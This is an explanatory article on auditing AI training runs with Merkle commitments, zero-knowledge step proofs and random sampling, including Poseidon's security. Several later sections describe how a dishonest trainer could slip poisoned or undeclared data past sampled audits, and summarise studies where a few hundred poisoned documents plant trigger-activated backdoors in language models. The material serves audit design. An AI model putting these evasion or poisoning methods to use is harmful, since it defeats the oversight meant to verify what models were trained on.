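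The order doesn't depend on the weights, so the trainer can produce this proof before the epoch starts. The trainer can also put the reordered leaves into a new Merkle tree, where each batch of 2,048 records fills a complete subtree. Checking a batch against the new root takes 2,047 hashes within the subtree and 19 above it, compared with 61,440 for checking each record's path separately. In the original tree, computing shared nodes only once would reduce the 61,440 to about 39,000. Neither method reduces the much larger amount of computation needed to hash the text.

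A lookup argument proves that every value in one list appears in a second list, called the table, even if some values repeat. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the trainer sorts the values it used and rearranges the table to line up with them. Each value must equal either the value before it or the table entry in the same position. For records 4, 4 and 11, the first 4 equals its table entry, the second equals the 4 before it, and 11 equals its table entry.

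A lookup suits sampling with replacement, but it would not detect a repeated record in a run that should follow a permutation. The computation it needs in this version grows with the length of the longer list, so checking 2,048 Merkle paths takes much less computation than looking up 2,048 records in a table of a billion.

### How far to trust Poseidon

The batch check is secure only if nobody can find collisions in its hash function, Poseidon. Poseidon dates from 2019, and as of August 2026 Ivezic knew of no practical break of the version with the full number of rounds and recommended settings. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) presents new attacks on versions with fewer rounds and also describes the recommended settings as intact.

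The Ethereum Foundation has paid researchers to attack Poseidon since 2024. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) lists a prize for finding two inputs whose outputs agree in several numbers. Agreement in seven would be a full collision. Someone claimed the prize for three in April 2026, but three numbers contain only about 93 bits, and brute force can match those in about 10¹⁴ attempts, so the claim alone doesn't indicate a weakness. Attacks on shortened versions of Poseidon have continued to improve, and Ivezic reports that researchers still can't reliably estimate how hard the full function is to attack.

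Poseidon2, a faster successor, has done worse in this testing. It mixes its internal values with a simpler matrix, which attackers can exploit to skip some rounds. *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026) improved the best algebraic collision attack on one recommended version by a factor of 2¹⁰⁶. That version still meets its claimed security level, but its safety margin is much smaller than it seemed. In response, the foundation's programme returned to the original Poseidon. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable in their design, but this result is a reason to prefer the original.

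The trainer must not choose the hash function's internal settings, so the auditor should insist on published settings that nobody chose for this run. *Midpoint Reset* (Jo, August 2026) presents a collision for all 28 rounds of one version of Poseidon. Jo found it by designing the mixing matrix to suit constants that were already fixed, and the matrix passed the prescribed checks. The attack doesn't apply to the standard matrix, but a trainer who supplied their own matrix could plant a collision in the same way.

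Software can also introduce collisions that the hash function doesn't have. vuln.today's security notice *CVE-2026-32129* describes a Poseidon library in which appending zeros to some short inputs didn't change their hash. If token number 0 is a real token, a flaw like this could let a trainer add it to the end of a text without changing the leaf. Using fixed-length records, or including the length in the hash, prevents this.

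In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the foundation was abandoning Poseidon in favour of an established hash function for Ethereum's base layer. Ivezic attributes the decision mainly to proof systems that can now handle ordinary hashes quickly. Ivezic also reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

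A trainer faces a similar choice between SHA-256 and Poseidon. If it already proves full training steps, SHA-256 adds almost no computation by comparison, so Poseidon's greater efficiency hardly justifies the extra uncertainty. Poseidon is more attractive for checking every batch of a long run on a conventional proof system.

The proof system can fail even if the hash function is sound. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported in December that a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers. According to other headlines, that system was BN254, an elliptic curve on which many compact proofs rely. A trainer who can break the curve behind such a proof may be able to forge a passed batch check without finding a hash collision. If the trainer has kept the records, salts and paths, the auditor can ask for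 a new proof against the same dataset root, using a different proof system.

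## Tying the checked batch to the weight update

A trainer can pass the batch check and still compute the weight update from other data. To rule this out, the trainer must also prove that it computed the update from the checked batch.

### Using one commitment in both proofs

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y as w·x. Its error on a record is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient for that record is (wx − y)x. The second epoch of the toy run starts with records 4, 11 and 3. Suppose w is 2 at that point and the learning rate is 0.1.

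| Record | x | y | Gradient at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average gradient is 1, so w should become 1.9. If the trainer replaces record 11 with an outside record that has x = 2 and y = 9, the gradient for that record is −10, the average is −3, and w becomes 2.3.

If nothing connects the two proofs, the trainer can prove that records 4, 11 and 3 are the prescribed batch, and also that some batch moves w from 2 to 2.3. Both statements are true. The missing connection is c_B, the batch commitment that the trainer published during training. The update circuit should take it as a public input, together with hₜ and hₜ₊₁, the hashes of the training state before and after the step. The circuit then does the following:

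1. Hash the private training state and require the result to equal hₜ.
2. Hash the private records and require the result to equal c_B.
3. Turn the records into model inputs by the declared rules.
4. Compute the error and the gradient.
5. Apply the optimizer.
6. Hash the new state and require the result to equal hₜ₊₁.

To justify 2.3, the trainer would now need a different batch with the same commitment, which means finding a hash collision.

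Line 2 hashes the text again, and this hashing is most of the work of the batch check. Akgül and colleagues avoid the repetition by proving membership and the update in one circuit. VeriLoRA's proof of a step's computation is tied to a dataset only if it shares a commitment with a batch check.

### Proving a gradient

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to get Z = XW, and G is the gradient of the error with respect to Z. The backward pass then computes XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, which it passes to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three matrix products for each one needed to run the model.

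*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) spares the trainer from proving every multiplication separately by using the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about random combinations of their entries. Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that XY has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). After the trainer commits to all three matrices, the auditor picks random multipliers, such as 1 and 3 for the rows and 2 and 1 for the columns. The rows of X then combine to (10, 14), the columns of Y to (16, 22), and the entries of the claimed product to 468. The claim passes because 10·16 + 14·22 is also 468. If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, the claimed product would have combined to 471 and the check would have failed.

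For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this kind of check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

Other operations don't fit this pattern. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, needs a decision about each number. Sun and colleagues have the trainer supply the absolute value Z′ of each input Z and a bit S, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Three equations then cover both directions of the computation:

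Z = Z′(2S − 1)

A = Z′S

G_Z = G_A S

A is the output, G_A is the gradient arriving from the next layer, and G_Z is the gradient passed back. If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so A and G_Z are both 0. The proof multiplies the second equation by a random number r and the third by r², then combines all three into one.

The trainer commits to these values at every layer, so each layer of each step becomes a separate claim of the same form. Sun and colleagues can therefore prove many layers and steps together, in any order.

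Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, is harder to prove. It took 56% to 64% of the proving time in zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues' system for proving a language model's performance.

### Chaining the steps

The training state includes more than the weights. AdamW, the optimizer that Akgül and colleagues use, keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. The first one follows

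mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

With their setting of β₁ = 0.9, the current batch's gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in the new average. If the proof left mₜ unchecked, the trainer could give it any value. In the toy step, a false mₜ of −3.44 and the correct gradient of 1 give an average of about −3, as if training had used the outside record. The state hash must therefore cover the weights and both averages, and both averages must be 0 at the start of the run.

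The auditor also checks that each step starts from the hash that the previous step ended with. This exposes any undeclared step in between, because the trainer could add it to the chain only by proving that it used the prescribed batch. The hash should also include the step number. Otherwise, the trainer could run one step twice and skip another.

Akgül and colleagues define the state hash in two ways that don't agree. One is simply a hash of the weights. The other is a hash of the run's history:

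hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Here Δₜ is the update, ηₜ is the learning rate, and the metadata includes the step number and the batch commitment. Someone who downloads the finished model can recompute the first hash from the weights alone, but needs a record of every update to recompute the second, the history hash. The history hash is still useful because it preserves the batch commitments a publisher would need to search the batches later. A trainer could include both hashes in every step proof.

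A run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 proofs. With recursion, the trainer uses a new circuit to prove that two step proofs are valid and that the second starts where the first ended. The new proof shows only the first and last hashes. The trainer then merges the new proofs in pairs in the same way, and after 14 rounds in total, a single proof covers the whole run. Akgül and colleagues report 220 kilobytes for a step proof and 4.1 megabytes for a final proof. Without recursion, the 10,000 step proofs would total 2.2 gigabytes.

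Folding merges claims before the trainer has proved any of them. As Namazi and colleagues describe it, the trainer combines the private values a₁ and a₂ behind two claims into a₁ + r·a₂, where r is random, and proves only the combined claim. If the equations contain products, combining the values produces cross terms, which the trainer must also commit to.

Training has to go in order, but proving doesn't. Once the trainer has saved the intermediate states, separate machines can work on separate steps.

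A long chain of proofs is slightly less secure than a single proof because one forged proof is enough to break it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow for a loss of about 25 bits of security over millions of steps. Their proof system starts with 128 bits, so about 103 remain.

### Systems that prove updates

The systems from 2023 and 2024 worked on small networks, and their timings are now mainly of historical interest. Sun and colleagues built zkDL. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which uses recursion to merge its proofs of individual training steps. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, proves each step separately.

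| System | Model and batch | Time to prove one step | Proof size | Data and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 8 layers, 10 million weights, 64 images | Under 1 second | Grows more slowly than the number of steps | Committed training data |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights, 16 images | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB for any number of steps | Batches from a committed dataset |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights, 1 image | 47.5 to 328 seconds | 9 kB per step | Sorted commitments, order from public randomness |
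| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Adapters for a language model, 64 sequences | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | About 220 to 240 kB per step, 4 to 6 MB for a run | Membership and sampling rule inside the step proof |

Liang and colleagues quote the Kaizen figures from a later version. In February 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues had reported 22 minutes per step. Even at 882 seconds per step, proving one epoch of 50,000 images in batches of 16 would take about 32 days on the same hardware.

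According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither zkDL nor Kaizen implemented softmax, so both trained classifiers on a different error measure. An auditor of either system would also need the seed and permutation checks to confirm the order of the records.

ZkAudit includes softmax and fixes the order, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured proofs for single steps only. They trained the models in full and estimated what it would have cost to prove each whole run. The cheapest run that came within 1% of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282 to prove. They expected folding to reduce costs at least tenfold but didn't build it.

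Verifiable Fine-Tuning is the only system in the table for language models. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

y = (W + BA)x

The rank is the number of rows in A and columns in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Akgül and colleagues report that proving one step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At those speeds, proving one pass over their dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take about 15 hours at rank 8 and 27 hours at rank 16. They also report that changing the learning rate or one of AdamW's settings made the proofs fail immediately.

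These timings are hard to reconcile with other measurements. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove only the forward pass of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, on one sequence of 512 tokens. Akgül and colleagues report less than half that time at rank 8, even though a training step also has a backward pass and their batch of 64 sequences with 2,048 tokens each has 256 times as many tokens. They used servers with two to four GPUs, while Liang and colleagues used one GPU, but this explains only a small part of the difference. A much smaller base model could explain more of it.

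Another possible explanation is that the step proof omits the matrix products in the frozen layers. Akgül and colleagues' cost formula counts the trainable weights and the attention calculations, but not these products. The gradient for A and B depends on them, so if the proof doesn't cover them, the trainer could make up the numbers that reach the adapters, and the batch commitment would no longer determine the update.

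The reported aggregation times don't describe one pass over the data either. Akgül and colleagues give 8.7 minutes to merge an epoch of 10,000 steps, but one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes only about 3,100 steps. Their results are better evidence for the design than for any estimate of how long it would take to prove a real fine-tuning run.

Governance analyses have concluded that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for full training of the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* disputes this with a design in which the trainer proves only selected steps.

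### Changes between the record and the model's input

A model rarely receives a record exactly as it appears in the Merkle tree. Preprocessing may crop, mirror or recolour an image, or shorten or pad a text. If preprocessing happens outside the circuit, the trainer can prove that it opened the right record and then feed the model something else. Line 3 of the update circuit is meant to prevent this.

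Even permitted changes to the training pictures give the trainer some control over the gradient. Suppose the training software shifts each picture by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically and mirrors half of them at random. Each picture then has 162 versions, and a batch of three has about 4.3 million. A trainer who can choose among them can search for the batch whose gradient best suits their purpose. The random changes should therefore come from the training seed, and the circuit should apply them.

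The loss mask is an easier target in language models. It's a list of zeros and ones that selects which tokens count towards the error. In training on questions and answers, for example, the mask usually excludes the question, so that the model learns only to produce the answer. Liang and colleagues write the error as

L = −Σ mᵢ₊₁ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where mᵢ₊₁ is the mask for the next token, xᵢ₊₁. If every entry in a record's mask is 0, the record contributes nothing to the gradient. A trainer who could set the mask freely could open a client's record, run the model on it, prove the whole step correctly and learn nothing from it. Putting the mask in the leaf or computing it by a fixed rule closes this gap.

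Trainers sometimes save work by running the frozen part of a network once and storing its outputs, called features. If they train on stored features, they must also prove that the features came from the committed records. ZkAudit handles this by including the frozen layers' forward pass in the proof.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and tolerances

GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, but proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the trainer multiplies each value by a scale factor and rounds the result.

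Rounding can erase an update. With a scale factor of 4,096, a weight change of 0.0001 becomes 0.41, which rounds to 0, while a factor of 32,768 makes it 3.3, which rounds to 3. Moving from the smaller factor to the larger one raises ZkAudit's proving time for one image from 47.5 to 328 seconds, because higher precision needs larger lookup tables.

Careless conversion to whole-number arithmetic can make softmax give the wrong probabilities. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials are 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each exponential by the sum and rounding to a whole number gives 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by the scale factor first rounds it to 2, so the results are 250 and 500, which represent 1/4 and 1/2. Multiplying the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing by the original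 sum gives 333 and 667, which is almost exact.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues train the model itself in fixed-point arithmetic, so the circuit can repeat the same calculation exactly. The cost in accuracy was small:

| Dataset | Fixed-point accuracy | Floating-point accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flowers | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Cars | 49.8% | 50.4% |

A trainer could instead train in floating point and prove a fixed-point copy of the calculation. The two results differ slightly, so the auditor has to accept a range of values, and a dishonest trainer can choose any value in the range.

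Akgül and colleagues describe a check of this kind that accepts a new weight if it lies within a tolerance τ of the calculated value. τ is the sum of the permitted softmax error, which is 0.003 by default, and the rounding error. An AdamW step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, and Namazi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 when they fine-tuned a language model with AdamW. At that rate, the tolerance would be about 60 times as large as an ordinary update, so the trainer could ignore the batch, move the weights in another direction and still pass the check.

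This is what the formula implies as written, but an implementation might be stricter. The softmax tolerance belongs on the probabilities, where a small error leads to a small error in the gradient. A safer design has no tolerance on the weights. It specifies every approximation and rounding rule, makes the circuit's result the official state, and starts the next step from that state. The trainer then has to release the fixed-point model, not the one its GPUs would have produced with ordinary arithmetic.

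### Proofs about the finished model

Proving every step takes so much computation that some protocols instead prove a property of the finished model. For simple models, a protocol can prove that the weights are close to optimal for the committed dataset.

In the one-weight example, suppose records 4, 11 and 3 are the whole dataset. The average gradient is (6w − 9)/3, which is 0 at w = 1.5, so that value gives the smallest error. At w = 1.6, the gradient is 0.2. The error curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so a gradient of 0.2 means that w is exactly 0.1 from the optimum. More generally, if the curvature is at least μ in every direction,

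distance from the optimum ≤ size of the gradient / μ

The trainer proves that the gradient over the whole dataset is small, and the auditor can use this to calculate how far the weights could be from the optimum. The method takes one gradient calculation, however many steps training took.

Such a proof doesn't show which batches the trainer used. The trainer may have used them in any order, skipped some or trained on outside data. But the proof limits how much outside data could have affected the final weights, because they must be close to a point that the committed dataset alone determines. For a publisher, that can be more useful than a list of correct batches. The argument doesn't apply to large neural networks, whose error has many low points and flat regions. Very different weights can all have a gradient near 0, so the dataset no longer determines a single model.

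zkLLMPoT avoids the training path in another way. Liang and colleagues prove the statement

v = L(f_θ(S))

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for texts the auditor chooses afterwards, and v for the model's error on them. The protocol can also compare the model with an earlier committed version, so a trainer could prove that fine-tuning improved it on medical texts. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's error from 1.32 to 0.99. Many different collections of papers could produce an improvement like that, so the proof would be evidence about the kind of data and not about any batch.

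The protocol is also less complete than its timings suggest. Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so their totals of 41 to 59 seconds, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, are estimates for a full proof.

ZKPROV makes the most ambitious claim with the least evidence about training. Namazi and colleagues say that a valid proof implies that the authorised dataset influenced the model. The provider of the model actually proves four things:

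1. An authority signed the description of the dataset, which includes its Merkle root.
2. The weight difference ΔW equals the tuned weights minus the base weights.
3. For each layer, the provider correctly multiplied ΔW by a vector v derived from the signed description and added up the results.
4. A hash combines the commitment to the description with the user's question and the model's answer.

None of these involves a gradient or the contents of a record. In the one-weight example, if the base weight is 2 and the provider trains it to 2.3 on the outside record, then ΔW is 0.3. If v is 7, the provider reports 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the proof passes. It would also pass for a random ΔW, because the provider calculates the product from whatever weights it has.

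The formal security argument doesn't fill this gap. Under Namazi and colleagues' definition, a provider cheats successfully only by using a description that the authority never signed, so taking a properly signed description and training on something else doesn't count as cheating. The four statements also don't cover the calculation that produced the answer, so the answer could come from a different model.

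This explains why the proofs take only 0.8 to 1.5 seconds for 8 to 32 layers. They establish that the provider holds a signed description of a dataset and a pair of models. A hospital checking whether a provider had trained on its records could keep the signed root but would need chained step proofs instead of the product with v.

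## Checking only a random sample of steps

A chain of step proofs covers a whole run only if the trainer proves every step. For the largest models that takes too much computation, so published designs have the trainer log every step and prove only a random selection.

### Why large runs rely on samples

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one step of a model with 405 billion weights would cost $14,000. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, compared with about $100 million for the training itself. Each proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so proving the whole run on them would take about 80 years.

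Sampling predates this design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, in which the trainer proves only randomly chosen parts of training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of a developer's chips and match the weights saved on them to a stored training transcript. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure processor recomputes the gradients of a few random steps because it is much slower than the GPU doing the training, and its certificate covers only those steps.

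### From the first commitment to a challenge

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has four stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the dataset root, the starting weights and the private training specification.
2. The auditor picks random record numbers. The trainer performs one full step on those records from the starting weights and proves it in zero knowledge.
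3. During training, the trainer publishes a log entry for every step.
4. The auditor selects steps from the log, and the trainer proves that they followed the specification.

The opening proof in the second stage ties the commitment to a procedure that runs on the trainer's hardware. The auditor chooses the records after the commitment, so the trainer can't prepare the result in advance. The resulting weights become the first state in the log, so the rule for the data order must exempt this step. The proof doesn't provide evidence about later steps.

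Each log entry extends a hash chain:

Aₜ = H("link" ‖ Aₜ₋₁ ‖ Cₜ ‖ nₜ ‖ t)

Cₜ is a Merkle root over the training state and the intermediate results of step t, and nₜ is a fingerprint of the traffic between the trainer's machines, taken by a device on the network. The intermediate results include six sets of numbers from each layer, among them the layer's input and output. As in any hash chain, the last value, A_T, fixes the whole log.

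To answer a challenge, the trainer reloads the saved weights and repeats the step on its GPUs. It then passes the intermediate results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly. The program opens randomly chosen entries of each large matrix against the published roots and recomputes only those entries. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 randomly chosen entries include none of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

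Challenges can also cover less than a full step:

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost | Number in the suggested audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The suggested audit would cost $326,000, about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. All these figures are estimates for a design that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has produced such a proof for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. A fundamental obstacle to producing one would force a redesign of the protocol.

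### Keeping the audit seed secret until the log is frozen

The audit seed σ determines which steps the trainer must prove. The auditor and trainer use it in this order:

1. Before training, the auditor picks σ and a random salt ρ, and publishes a commitment such as H(σ ‖ ρ).
2. The trainer trains the model and publishes the log.
3. The auditor signs A_T, which freezes the log.
4. The auditor reveals σ and ρ, and anyone can check them against the commitment.
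5. A pseudorandom function keyed with σ selects the steps, then the layers and entries to check within each step. Each kind of choice has its own label, as with the training seed.

Suppose the auditor will check one of the four steps in the toy run. If the trainer learns in advance that the auditor will check the third step, it can train on pirated books in the other three and perform the third correctly. The proof will pass because the third step follows from the weights it started with. In a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 checks, a leaked seed would let the trainer cheat on the other 99,000 steps without any risk of being caught.

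The auditor commits to σ in advance so that it can't choose the steps after reading the log. Otherwise, a hostile auditor could pick the steps most likely to expose trade secrets, and a friendly one could avoid suspicious steps. A friendly auditor could still secretly tell the trainer σ, so outsiders should insist on a beacon value released after the freeze.

Hashing the finished log to get σ has the same weakness as deriving the training seed from the dataset root, because the trainer could keep changing a salt in the last log entry until the sample missed every false step.

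Checking during training can also help a provider avoid detection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system in which a client audits outsourced fine-tuning by recomputing blocks of it on secure hardware. If the client starts before training ends, the provider may notice how often the hardware runs and which blocks the client tends to check, and cheat on other blocks instead. The client can prevent this by waiting until the provider has submitted every commitment.

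### The chance of missing every false step

Suppose that a fraction f of the steps are false and the auditor picks k steps independently. Each pick lands on a correct step with probability 1 − f, so the chance of missing every false step is

(1 − f)ᵏ

This formula allows the auditor to pick the same step twice. If the auditor picks k different steps from a run of T steps, m of them false, the first pick misses with probability (T − m)/T, the second with probability (T − m − 1)/(T − 1), and so on. The exact chance of missing them all is

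(T − m)/T · (T − m − 1)/(T − 1) · … · (T − m − k + 1)/(T − k + 1)

Every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − f, so picking different steps always does slightly better.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work with a sample of 1,000 steps from a run in which 1% of steps are false. The simple formula puts the chance that the sample contains no false steps at 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. For a run of 100,000 steps, the exact formula gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The length of the run hardly matters when the fraction of false steps stays the same.

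Their full bound adds the other ways in which a false run could pass:

error ≤ T·ε_c + k·[(1 − u)ʳ + r·n·(1 − v)^q] + (1 − f)ᵏ + (k + 1)·ε_p + ε_s

| Term | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| T·ε_c | The trainer opens a logged commitment to different data |
| k·[(1 − u)ʳ + r·n·(1 − v)^q] | The auditor selects a false step but checks the wrong layers or entries |
| (1 − f)ᵏ | The auditor selects no false step |
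| (k + 1)·ε_p | The trainer forges the opening proof or a step proof |
| ε_s | The audit seed leaks or changes, or someone breaks the sampling function or the signature |

In the second term, u is the fraction of a false step's layers that are wrong, and r is the number of layers the auditor checks. Each layer has n large matrix products. In a wrong product, a fraction v of the entries are false, and the auditor checks q of the product's entries.

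Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ the dominant term, but it dominates only if the checks inside each step are thorough. If each false step is wrong in just one of its 126 layers and the auditor checks ten layers per step, a sampled step reveals an error with probability 0.01 × 10/126. The auditor would then find no errors in 1,000 sampled steps about 45% of the time.

The low price and the low error probability also come from different audits. The $326,000 audit proves only ten full steps. If 1% of all steps were false, there would be about a 90% chance that none of those ten was false. The audit's smaller challenges catch a false step only when they land on the operation that breaks the rules. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

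### Trainers who use more data than they declare

Large amounts of undeclared data are much easier to find. Suppose a trainer commits to a dataset but trains on a times as much data, so only a fraction 1/a of what it uses is declared. The auditor picks random positions in the logged inputs and asks the trainer to open them against the dataset root. One opening finds declared data with probability 1/a, and Q openings all do so with probability a^(−Q). The chance of catching the trainer is therefore

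1 − a^(−Q)

| Data used, compared with data declared | Undeclared share | Openings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 9% | 49 |
| 1.001 times | 0.1% | 4,608 |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derived the formula and the first three results for regulators who want to know whether a trainer used more computing power than it declared. They estimate that an audit limited to this question would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

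The formula assumes that the trainer used the logged inputs. In the second step of the toy run, the trainer could log records 10, 3 and 8, compute the update from a pirated book, and later open the three records. Every opening would pass, however many the auditor requested. To detect the substitution, the auditor has to check the calculation from the logged input to the new weights.

### When a few altered records are enough

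Consider a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 records in each batch. The auditor fully checks 1,000 random steps, including every record and the whole update. The trainer has replaced 250 of the run's 100 million records with outside texts. The chance of finding at least one depends on how the trainer spread them:

| Where the altered records are | Auditor checks every record in each sampled step | Auditor opens one random record in each sampled step |
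|---|---|---|
| All in one step | 1% | 0.25% |
| 25 in each of 10 steps | 10% | 0.25% |
| 5 in each of 50 steps | 40% | 0.25% |
| 1 in each of 250 steps | 92% | 0.25% |

If the auditor opens one record in each sampled step, the chance of detection depends only on the total number of altered records. The auditor opens 1,000 records, and each has a 250 in 100 million chance of being altered. If the auditor instead checks every record in each sampled step, the trainer does best by packing the altered records into as few steps as possible. Finding a single false step with 99% probability would require checking 99,000 steps.

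A proof may not check a selected step fully. An altered record in a batch of 1,000 occupies only 0.1% of the first layer's input, so a proof that samples 4,605 entries of that input would miss it about 1% of the time.

A few hundred records can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents made models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If a trainer added that share of undeclared data, the auditor would need about 2.9 million random openings for a 99% chance of finding any.

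The same experiments suggest that the attack might fail if the trainer packed all 250 poisoned records into one ordinary step. In the main tests, the records were scattered at random through training. In separate tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights, the attack needed more poisoned records when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because a model must take several successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

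Lasting effects may also require more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into software agents using only clean data. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the model with 4 billion weights showed the hidden behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate for the second trigger was 1.4%. Success rose with model size, so larger models might need fewer poisoned documents. If a trainer scattered 2,500 outside records through the example run, an auditor who fully checked 1,000 steps would almost certainly find some.

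A dishonest trainer can do more than an outside attacker, who can only plant documents. Halfway through the run, it could copy the weights to another machine, train them on poisoned text for as many steps as it liked, and log the result as the outcome of one ordinary step on the prescribed batch. All the later steps would be correct, so the substitution could be caught only by checking that one step, which has a 1% chance of being checked. The log wouldn't show an unusually large change in the weights, because it contains only hashes of them.

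Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their audit has only about a k/T chance of catching a single well-placed false step. AFTUNE likewise concludes that a cheater should concentrate changes in as few blocks as possible. Liu and Sharma report that replaying 1% of updates detected additions, removals and substitutions of data with near certainty at the scale of known poisoning attacks. However, the changes in those tests were spread evenly through the run.

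The auditor can improve the chance of detecting a particular kind of cheating by focusing checks where it is most likely to occur. For poisoned data, *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends checking the blocks where data enters the model. One published attack used 1,401 poisoned records, which would touch at least 22 groups of four steps, so checking 10% of the input blocks would catch it about 90% of the time. The trainer must not know about this preference, or it could process the correct records in the first few layers and switch to results from other records in a later block.

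If the trainer proves membership and order for every batch, and the verifier checks only a random sample of the updates, the trainer has to log the correct batch even when it trains on something else. None of these checks detects poisoned documents that were already in the committed dataset.

Sampling may still deter a trainer that has a lot to lose. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. But if the chance of detection is 1%, a trainer that weighs only gains and losses will cheat unless its loss from getting caught would be at least 99 times its gain from cheating.

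### Lost data and storage windows

The trainer can prove a sampled step only if it still has the data behind the log entry. Sometimes it won't, because disks fail and files go missing. Even then, the auditor must count every sampled step the trainer can't prove as a failed check and never draw a replacement.

If the auditor excused lost steps, a trainer could claim a disk failure whenever the sample included a false step. In the example with 250 false steps, the sample contains two or three of them on average, so excusing up to five lost steps in 1,000 would reduce the chance of catching the trainer from 92% to about 4%.

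Keeping everything takes a lot of storage. One copy of 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes and 100,000 steps need 81,000 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider 81 terabytes modest for a large computing cluster. Their figure covers only the weights, but proving the update also requires the optimizer's two running averages. At four bytes per number, these would add 3.2 terabytes per step and bring the total for 100 steps to about 405 terabytes.

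The trainer could instead save the full training state at intervals and recompute the steps in between. This works only if recomputing them reproduces every bit, because a single different bit would change the hash. A failed reconstruction must also count as a failed check.

Another option is to divide the run into windows of, say, 100 steps and audit them one at a time:

1. Before a window starts, the auditor commits to a new audit seed for it, or both sides name a future beacon value.
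2. The trainer completes the window and publishes its log entries.
3. The auditor signs the end of the window, along with the deadlines for the proofs.
4. The auditor reveals the seed, which selects steps from that window.
5. The trainer proves those steps before deleting the data behind them.

If one of these seeds leaks early, it exposes only its own window. Checking one step from each of 1,000 windows gives the same 1% chance of finding a single false step as sampling from the whole run, but it is better at catching long stretches of cheating. For example, 250 false steps in a row would fill at least one window completely, so the auditor would be certain to check a false step.

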